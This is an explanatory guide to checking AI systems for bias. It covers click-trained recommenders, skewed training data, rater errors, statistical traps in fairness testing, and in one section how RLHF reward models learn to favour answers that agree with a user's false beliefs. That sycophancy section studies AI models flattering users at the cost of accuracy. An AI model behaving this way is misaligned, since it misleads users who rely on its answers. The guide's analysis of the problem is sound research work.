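Many systems infer what people want from what they click, watch or scroll past. These are often snap decisions, which tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that an algorithm trained on quick choices will therefore favour people's own groups more than those people would want.

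They describe the idea with a simple model. Let u be how much a user values a post. Let g be 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 if it comes from someone inside it. Let b be the strength of the user's bias, which is larger when the user chooses quickly. The probability of a click is then

1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

If u is 1, the user clicks on a post from their own group 73 per cent of the time. With invented values for the bias, they click on an equally valued post from the other group 71 per cent of the time when they choose carefully (b = 0.1) and 65 per cent when they choose quickly (b = 0.4). An algorithm that ranks posts by clicks will put the other group's post lower although the user values both equally. The equation works as intended only for posts that the user values positively. If u is −1, the same quick bias raises the probability of a click on the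 other group's post from 27 to 35 per cent.

Ranking can also magnify a small bias. Suppose posts from a user's own group get clicks 52 per cent of the time on average and other posts 50 per cent, with a lot of variation from post to post. If we picked one post of each kind at random, the one from the user's own group would be more popular only slightly more than half the time. But an algorithm that used only the group would predict 52 per cent for every post from the user's own group and 50 per cent for every other post, so it would rank all the posts from the user's own group above all the others. Real algorithms use more information about each post, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

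Agan and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. They randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. They compared how the two algorithms ranked films for the same group of other participants.

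| Experiment | Condition | Participants' preference for their own group | Algorithm's advantage for own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 981 people | Unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |
| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |

The experiment with 981 people fits the theory. The one with white men gives it much less support, because their preference for their own group was, if anything, smaller when they hurried. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices and can therefore reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices. But an algorithm can also pick up a chance pattern in a few thousand choices and apply it consistently. In either case, finding no significant bias in the training data does not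 guarantee that the rankings will be free of it.

A larger experiment may settle the question. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered plans to test 1,600 white men in rushed and unhurried conditions. Even that experiment can reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.1 percentage points. The difference among the 981 people was smaller, at 1.7 points, so it needs confirmation.

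The researchers also looked for the effect on Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they put more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts. In the main study, 662 US users shared their screens while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds, and the users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Posts by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers detected no such difference among the 436 users whose friend suggestions the assistants recorded, and the data ruled out one larger than about 0.19 places.

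A study of 200 users in India, which looked at religion instead of race, found a similar result for News Feed, a difference of 1.11 places. It found no clear difference for friend suggestions either, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to 0.84 places.

These results are consistent with the theory but don't isolate the effect of speed, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked different questions about them. Users said how much they wanted to see a post, but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend. Another possible explanation is that News Feed favours close friends, who are more often of the same race, though the difference remained when the researchers set family members aside.

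People's reactions can add to a bias in the ranking. Among 104 US Facebook users, people of the user's own race wrote 44.7 per cent of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts Facebook displayed and 59.9 per cent of the last ten posts the user had reacted to. If Facebook trains its algorithm on those reactions, the ranking could become more biased.

Someone checking a system like this should ask which behaviours it learns from and how much thought people give to each. According to a 2021 report in the *New York Times*, TikTok's formula combined predictions of likes, comments and viewing time. Writing a comment takes more thought than letting a video play. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, and training a second model to predict where their clicks differ from their answers. The platform could then correct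 the rankings for everyone. If it has no such answers, it can compare a more automatic behaviour with a less automatic one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, proposing that algorithms act as thought partners that help people reach more considered choices.

### Biased programmers or biased data

People who suspect a system of bias often blame either its programmers or its data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared the two explanations in an experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Sixty were freelancers, and the others were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores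 the researchers knew. Together, the algorithms made 8.2 million predictions.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received a sample skewed against women, which the experiment's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), calls a "dataset of convenience". Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting an unrepresentative sample. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. To test the finished algorithms for bias, they used pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for gender.

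A skewed sample can produce biased predictions even if the programmer is not prejudiced. Suppose women and men both average 260 points on a test, but the women in the training data average only 240 because of how someone collected the data. A model that fits these data will underestimate women's scores by about 20 points.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data produced less biased algorithms, and about a third of the benefit arose because they worked harder. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards, presumably because effort achieves more when the data are good.

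The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance, not their bias. For example, if a hypothetical model underestimates a group of people by 6 points on average and its variance falls from 100 to 80, its mean squared error for them drops from 136 to 116, but its bias is still 6 points. Better accuracy after bias training therefore doesn't show that a company's systems are less biased.

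The technical guide reduced bias when engineers understood it. But most didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. A checker who learns that a team had guidance on skewed data should ask to see the code that applies it.

The engineers also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal whether they linked careers with men more readily than with women. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores wrote less biased code. This is weak evidence that programmers' biases don't matter, because many psychologists consider such tests a poor guide to behaviour and only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

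Diversity did help in another way. Two men's prediction errors tended to resemble each other more than a man's and a woman's did, so averaging across genders improved accuracy. If two models' errors each have a variance of 100 and are unrelated, their average has an error variance of 50. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 90. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that both models share, and models that two engineers build from the same skewed sample will probably share one.

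In the experiment, the researchers chose the data and the target, and the engineers had to accept both. In a company, somebody decides to use the convenient dataset, and that person may be a programmer. The finding that data matter more than programmers therefore applies only to what programmers do after receiving the data, and it doesn't show that the people who chose the data were unbiased.

### Tracing a bias from a developer to a system

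To show that a developer's cognitive bias harmed someone, a researcher would have to measure the bias, link it to a decision about the system and link that decision to errors in use. Few studies do all of this. Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious error in a deployed system but did not study its designers. Agan and colleagues varied how quickly people chose, but those people were users, not developers. Cowgill and colleagues did test developers, but for an association between gender and careers, and the developers' algorithms were never meant for real hiring.

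Adepoju and Adepoju's more recent review doesn't fill this gap. It describes how developers' biases might enter a system but doesn't measure any. It also attributes the bias in the health-care case to sparse data, but more cost records would only have helped the algorithm predict cost, and the manufacturer found the same bias in records of 3.7 million patients.

A company could run part of the missing experiment itself by asking 20 teams to choose a target for the same health-care programme from the same list. Ten randomly selected teams would choose straight away, and the other ten would first write down what the programme was for and what each target would miss. If nine teams in the first group picked cost and only three in the second did, the first group probably overlooked something that a little thought would have revealed. The company could then train a model on each target to see how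 many patients of each race the oversight would have excluded.

Without such an experiment, a checker who finds a bad target should describe the target and the harm, and leave the designers' psychology out of the finding. A manufacturer can use its own records to test a claim like "The system predicts cost, and at the same score Black patients are sicker," as the manufacturer in this case did.

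## Checking the labels and ratings the system learned from

In the health-care case, insurance claims supplied the answers the algorithm learned to predict. The developers of a comment filter or a chatbot usually have no such records and rely on raters, so the model also learns any errors the raters share.

### How a rater's bias becomes a model's rule

Suppose a developer sends each comment to several raters and keeps the label that most of them choose. Each rater randomly mislabels one in five ordinary comments. Sixty per cent of the raters also share a misunderstanding, which is that they take a harmless phrase from an unfamiliar dialect for an insult.

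| Raters per comment | Ordinary comments with the wrong label | Harmless comments with the phrase that get the label "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

Extra raters remove most of the random errors. They make the shared error more common, because most raters make it and the majority decides.

The model can flag the phrase more often than the raters did. If it gives each kind of comment its most common label in the training data, it will flag every comment that contains the phrase, even though 40 per cent of raters saw nothing wrong with it.

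These figures assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Raters who see the same suggested label may all make the same mistake, and then even a large panel doesn't help much.

### Checking labels that software suggests

To save time, developers often let software suggest a label and ask people to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what affects people's willingness to make these corrections in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

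Each worker checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Workers who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. (Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57 per cent.)

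The two procedures can differ even when they are equally accurate, because a worker who accepts a wrong suggestion leaves the software's own error in the data. If the software makes more mistakes about one group's comments, the accepted mistakes bias that group's labels in one direction. A checker should therefore measure separately how often raters accepted wrong suggestions and how often they rejected right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that raters don't make extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

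Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a noticeable difference, but workers who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 workers had taken that survey, and nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

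The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only if they understood the reporting rules. A developer who says "humans reviewed every label" should explain which errors the reviewers could recognise.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions themselves swayed people. Agreement between raters can't show this either. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

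Raters' impressions of the software are a poor substitute for counting its errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that people who redrew the boxes software had placed around objects in pictures thought the software was less accurate than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong, even though its accuracy was the same for both groups. A similar experiment with text found no such difference.

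### Anchoring and order effects among paid raters

Raters who work without software can still be swayed by what they see first. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, reports that an earlier study by Eickhoff, *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, showed that workers judged the relevance of documents differently when they could see other workers' judgements or received information about a document in stages. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* reports that people strongly favoured answers near the top of a list, a preference partly independent of the answers' quality. The preference was stronger when those answers looked popular and when the list was long.

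Draws and colleagues looked for such effects in their own data. They paid 109 workers to label 643 search results on whether zoos should exist or whether social networking sites are good for society. The labels ran from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. Agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Workers who supported a cause tended to label results as more supportive of it (a correlation of 0.27), which suggests confirmation bias. Workers whose first label was high also tended to give higher labels afterwards (0.31), which suggests anchoring. But someone who habitually uses the top of a scale will give high labels throughout, without any anchoring. To distinguish anchoring from habit, a developer would have to choose each worker's first item at random and compare their labels on the same later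 items.

For their main study, the researchers dropped ambiguous search results and hired workers with better records. Agreement rose to 0.79, and both correlations were close to zero. But with only 56 workers, the study can't rule out a correlation of up to about 0.3 between the first label and the rest. Dropping the ambiguous results also made the task easier, which doesn't help a system that will have to handle ambiguous cases in use.

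Their checklist adapts one that Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony wrote in 2011 for business decisions. It has a question for each of 12 biases, and the questions are shortened here.

| Bias | Question about the task |
|---|---|
| Self-interest bias | Do raters gain anything by choosing a particular label? |
| Affect heuristic | Could raters favour things that they like? |
| Groupthink | Can raters see what other people thought? |
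| Salience bias | Does something irrelevant stand out, such as a title in capitals? |
| Confirmation bias | Do raters arrive with opinions about the subject? |
| Availability bias | Does the subject bring stereotypes to mind? |
| Anchoring | Could an early item become the reference point for later ones? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information colour the judgement? |
| Sunk cost effect | Do raters know at the start how long the task will take? |
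| Overconfidence | Is the task harder than it looks? |
| Disaster neglect | Do raters know what may follow if they do it badly? |
| Loss aversion | Do raters have reason to fear that they won't be paid? |

The last four questions are mainly about who takes the job and how carefully they finish it. The others are more likely to reveal a bias towards a particular label.

Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 papers from a leading conference on crowd work. They could not rule out anchoring in 81 per cent of the papers, and only eight considered cognitive biases even partly. A reader of those papers usually couldn't tell whether the datasets were biased, so the figure doesn't show that 81 per cent of them were.

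### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking raters the same question twice is one way to test their consistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had, in effect, answered the same question more than once. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings.) One rater gave a chatbot's reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

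In the harm ratings, contradictions like these were linked to a systematic difference in scores, not just random noise. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests.

The consistent raters may still have been wrong. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who score near the top of a scale have less room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore replace a lenient bias with a harsh one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve the trained model, so a developer who does so should report the results with and without them.

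Repeating a question also doesn't reveal when raters consistently understand it in different ways. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements between raters to taste in style, or to different views on when a model should refuse a request. Averaging brought the journey times closer to a true value, but it doesn't do that for these ratings, because they may not have a true value.

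### How training on preferences works

When raters compare a chatbot's answers instead of labelling them, the training has three steps.

1. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, until the scores predict the raters' choices well.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

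The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than its rival wins 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose raters add 0.5 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right. If two answers are equally good and only one agrees, the agreeing answer wins 62 per cent of the time. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices. If the agreeing answer wins 622 of 1,000 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln(622/378), or about 0.5, so the reward model scores agreement as if it were quality. A million more such comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

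If the agreeing answer is worse by 0.3, unbiased raters would choose it 43 per cent of the time. These raters choose it 55 per cent of the time, because the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in its favour. The agreeing answer wins most comparisons unless it is at least 0.5 worse.

The third step can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. In an idealised version of training, the odds of one answer against another are multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The table shows the effect on a model that initially gave each answer half the time.

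| Training strength (β) | Agreeing answer, equally good | Agreeing answer, somewhat worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 55% |
| 4 | 88% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% |

Raters who choose the worse answer 55 per cent of the time can thus produce a model that gives it 88 per cent of the time. The effect is smaller where the original model gives one answer almost every time. If it agreed with a false belief only 1 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.5 and a β of 4 would raise this to 7 per cent.

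An answer that agrees with the user can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still score below their average. For example, one agreeing answer might compete with ten different corrections, beating nine of them 60 per cent of the time and the tenth, a superb one, only 1 per cent of the time. It would win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its score would be 0.41 above each of the nine and 4.6 below the tenth, or about 0.1 below the corrections' average. A checker should therefore ask for the reward model's scores as well as the raters' choices.

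### Evidence that raters favour agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because raters like answers that spare the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, but a developer could by having other people rate the same answers.

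Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions.

They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This supports their account of the third step. It is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model that lacks the relevant facts might also score a false answer higher. In addition, the correction scored higher on most questions.

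One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 would cancel the raters' bonus exactly. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers, since a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. (Whether users notice or mind sycophancy is a separate question from whether raters reward it.)

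Raters might also score answers higher for being long or confident. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research showing that models used as graders prefer longer answers, but this doesn't establish that people do. A developer can test for these preferences by asking raters to compare a short answer with a padded version of it, or a hesitant answer with a confident one that makes the same claims.

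### Evidence that raters favour familiar wording

People tend to like what they have seen before, and text that is easy to read can seem truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore prefer conventional answers, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, and measured how predictable each answer was to a language model before any post-training. Raters tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The fitted weight on predictability was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

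Equally correct texts can still differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* points out that unpredictable text is often clumsy or incoherent. Some of these raters may therefore simply have preferred better writing.

If the bias is real, it can make a model's stereotypes stronger even though no rater endorses them. Suppose the original model makes the surgeon a man in 60 per cent of its stories, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. *Verbalized Sampling* derives what happens when the true quality of the answers is equal: training raises the odds to the power 1 + αβ, where α is the weight that raters give to predictability and β is again the training strength. With an invented α of 0.5 and a β of 4, the power is 3. The odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the surgeon is a man in 77 per cent of stories. With a β of 10, the figure is 92 per cent. (The weights from HelpSteer can't go straight into this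 calculation, because they describe average predictability per word fragment.)

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from the raters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes it to the form of the penalty in the third step, which makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions. If that is right, better ratings alone would not restore the variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that places the loss of variety at the preference stage. After training, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant the same thing. The test asks factual questions, though, so the developer may want a single answer.

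Other kinds of training don't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on example answers could become less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. A developer can measure how preference training affects variety by giving the model the same story prompt several hundred times before and after the training.

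### Whether choices can reveal what raters want

All these studies treat part of a rater's choice as preference and part as bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't justify this division.

They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. These don't rule out any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces the same actions whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

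The raters who add 0.5 for agreement are a simplified example. Each explanation below predicts that they will choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Value that raters place on agreement | Bias towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| They don't care about agreement but are biased | 0 | +0.5 |
| They want agreement and are not biased | +0.5 | 0 |
| They dislike agreement but are strongly biased | −0.5 | +1.0 |

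A developer who accepts the first explanation should remove the 0.5, and one who accepts the second should keep it.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule isn't enough to identify a person's wants and biases from their actions. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any sensible account of someone's wants and biases can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and reliably chooses what they want least. The reversed account predicts the same actions, and its program is only a few characters longer.

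They also argue that the sensible account is more complicated than some absurd ones, such as the idea that people want nothing and just act as they do. This argument is weaker. They give good reasons to think that human wants and biases are complicated, but a complicated account could still be the shortest way to describe complicated behaviour. The point about reversal doesn't depend on this argument.

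The observer needs an assumption about what people want or how they err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a few weak ones, with enough data, will be sufficient.

Later work gives some support to this hope. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines when unlimited data would reveal what people want, given an assumption about how their wants produce their choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores another approach, estimating the biases from data instead of fixing them in advance. This still requires a starting assumption, for instance that people are roughly rational.

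*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause a large error in what the system infers people want. In the paper's experiments, however, more accurate models of behaviour consistently led to more accurate inferences.

Many biases in ratings can be identified using a standard that nearly everyone would accept. Few people think an answer is better because it appears on the left of the screen, so if swapping two answers changes how often raters prefer each one, the developer can call the change a bias and measure it. The developer can also measure bias toward the user's beliefs on factual questions, because the capital of Australia doesn't depend on what the user believes. It is harder to say whether someone who asks for comfort after a bereavement should get a more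 agreeable answer. As with any claim about bias, the developer has to state a standard and defend it.

### What to request from the developer

A checker should start with the exact instructions that raters received. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) documents them well for a small study in which six people chose the picture that better matched a description. Raters were not to prefer a picture for being more common, realistic or attractive unless the description required it, and they could declare a tie. The paper also states that the left–right order of the pictures was random and reports how well each pair of raters agreed. Raters may still not follow such instructions, since telling people to be objective often has little effect.

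Agreement rates need a correction for chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90 per cent of comments as acceptable. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of comments (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement ((91 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.5). The checker should also ask whether the developer calculated agreement before or after discarding disputed items. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the public version of the well-known dataset HelpSteer2 leaves out answers on which raters strongly disagreed. Even high agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, as the journey times showed.

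The developer should have randomised the order of items and answers and kept a record of it. If the new model's answer always appeared first, its wins might partly reflect that position. With random order, position adds noise to the ratings but doesn't favour either model. The record lets someone measure the effect of order later. Beck and colleagues randomised most of their tables but could not study order effects, because their software had not saved the sequence each worker saw.

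Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including some repeated and reworded items, and think even a small number would be useful. A developer who has none can still add them to the next round of rating.

The most informative check to request is blind re-labelling, in which new raters judge a sample of the same items without the information that may have swayed the first raters. To test for sycophancy, a developer could select 1,000 comparisons in which specialists consider the two answers equally good and only one agrees with the user. New raters would see the question without the user's opinion. If the original raters chose the agreeing answer 620 times and the new raters chose it 510 times, seeing the opinion probably caused most of the preference, since chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 45. In a Bradley–Terry model, the bonus for agreement would fall from 0.49 to 0.04.

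The answers must not reveal the opinion with a phrase like "as you rightly say". Both groups of raters should also come from the same pool and follow the same instructions, or the difference between their ratings may reflect who they are instead of what they saw.

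## Checking how the bias tests were run

Even with accurate labels, a test can be unfair, because the tester decides which cases to try, how many to run, what to measure and how to describe the result, and often works for the company that built the system. A tester who wants the system to pass can get that result without lying, by making each of these decisions in the product's favour. The best safeguard is a plan, dated before the first test, that states the groups, the measures, the number of cases and the largest difference the company will accept.

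### Where testers look and when they stop

Suppose a team tries its comment filter on 300 harmless comments and the filter flags none. If the true false positive rate is p and the tests are independent, a clean run of n tests has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the filter could still be flagging 1 per cent of harmless comments. Schwartz and colleagues write that no AI system can have zero risk of bias, and no finite number of clean tests could disprove this.

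The bound applies only to comments like the ones the team tried. People tend to test what they expect to work, often because it is what they know. If 290 of the comments were in standard English and 10 were in a dialect that nobody on the team speaks, the bound for the dialect is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent. The plan should therefore set a number of cases for each group. The cases also have to differ from one another. The team may learn little more from 300 rewordings of 30 comments than from the 30 originals, for which the bound is about 10 per cent.

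Testers can also keep testing until they get a result they like. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless comments, a batch of 100 harmless comments will have no wrong flags 37 per cent of the time. A tester who blames each bad batch on faulty data and draws another, up to a total of five, will get a clean batch 90 per cent of the time. A company can prevent this by fixing the number of cases in advance and reporting every batch, with the reasons for throwing any out.

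### Showing that two groups are treated alike

Testers often report "no significant difference" between two groups, and readers mistake this for a finding that there is no difference. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless comments from group A and 10 of 100 from group B. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to +12 percentage points, so the test was too small to distinguish a fair filter from a very unfair one.

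Researchers make this mistake too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested whether two language models that compare answers favour whichever answer comes first. One favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which was statistically significant, and the other did so on 17, which was not. The paper describes the second model as more balanced, but chance could easily account for a difference of four questions. The second model's rate of 59 per cent has a confidence interval of roughly 41 to 74 per cent, which includes the first model's 72 per cent.

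To show that two groups' rates are close, a tester has to choose a margin and reject the possibility that the gap exceeds it. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for a gap above the margin in each direction, and both must succeed. If the two true rates are equal, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin. The value z₁ is 1.645, which sets each test at the 5 per cent level. The value z₂ is 1.282, which gives an 80 per cent chance that both tests succeed. For false positive rates of about 5 per cent and a margin of 2 points:

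- (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 8.56
- 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095
- 0.02² = 0.0004
- n ≈ 8.56 × 0.095 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,030

The company therefore needs roughly 2,000 true negatives per group. If a tenth of comments are abusive, it has to collect about 2,260 comments from each group to get enough harmless ones. If the groups really do differ a little, with true rates of 5 and 6 per cent, it would need about 6,400 true negatives per group to show that the gap is under 2 points.

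### Choosing the measure afterwards

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. A critic who searches through enough groups and measures will therefore usually find a statistically significant difference, even in a system that treats everyone alike.

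The Holm correction deals with this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The tester ranks the p-values (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, until one fails. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) made 20 comparisons to test whether various remedies improved language models' verdicts, and five had p-values below 0.05. The three smallest passed, with two below 0.0001 and one at 0.0009. The fourth failed because its p-value, 0.0039, was above the threshold of 0.05/17, or 0.0029. Soumik declined to treat the other results as evidence of no effect, because a test on 400 cases could reliably detect only improvements of 4 to 5 points.

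A company that wants to hide bias can report only the comparisons that showed no significant difference. Suppose a filter has a real gap between groups on each of five measures, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. The company could then publish only that test and truthfully state that it found no significant difference on that measure. It may not even need a test to miss a real gap, because the usual group measures conflict when base rates differ, and a filter can be equal on one while unequal on another.

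*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing this: adding groups to the analysis or removing them, and searching for a measure that makes the system look fair. The paper argues that science's existing safeguards against selective reporting work against the first, but safeguards against the second are still at an early stage. A dated plan at least lets readers see the search by comparing the measures named in the plan with those in the final report. IntelliVision's settlement has a similar safeguard, requiring the company to keep any evidence that contradicts its test results.

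Some tests also need people to judge the output, for instance to decide whether a chatbot's reply is rude. These people should not know which group each reply was for or what result the company wants. An outside tester has less reason to want a favorable result, but still has some if it depends on repeat business. The contract should therefore require the company to publish the results whatever they are.

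### Language models as graders

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to grade answers. This grader picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or checks it against a list of criteria. In a bias test, a developer might use one to find out whether a chatbot answers two groups of users equally well. The grader's own biases then affect the result. If the chatbot writes longer answers to one group, using a grader that favors long answers can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

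**Position.** Estimates of the effect of answer order vary widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the grader. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the order of the parties in legal disputes and found significant position bias in eight models. Soumik gave five graders pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position.

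These results can all be true. Soumik's graders could declare a tie, so they didn't have to guess. A grader can also reverse many verdicts without favouring one side overall, by choosing the first answer on some close pairs and the second on others. Graders also differ in how often they reverse verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate of the eight graders did so less often, but even a strong one reversed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts.

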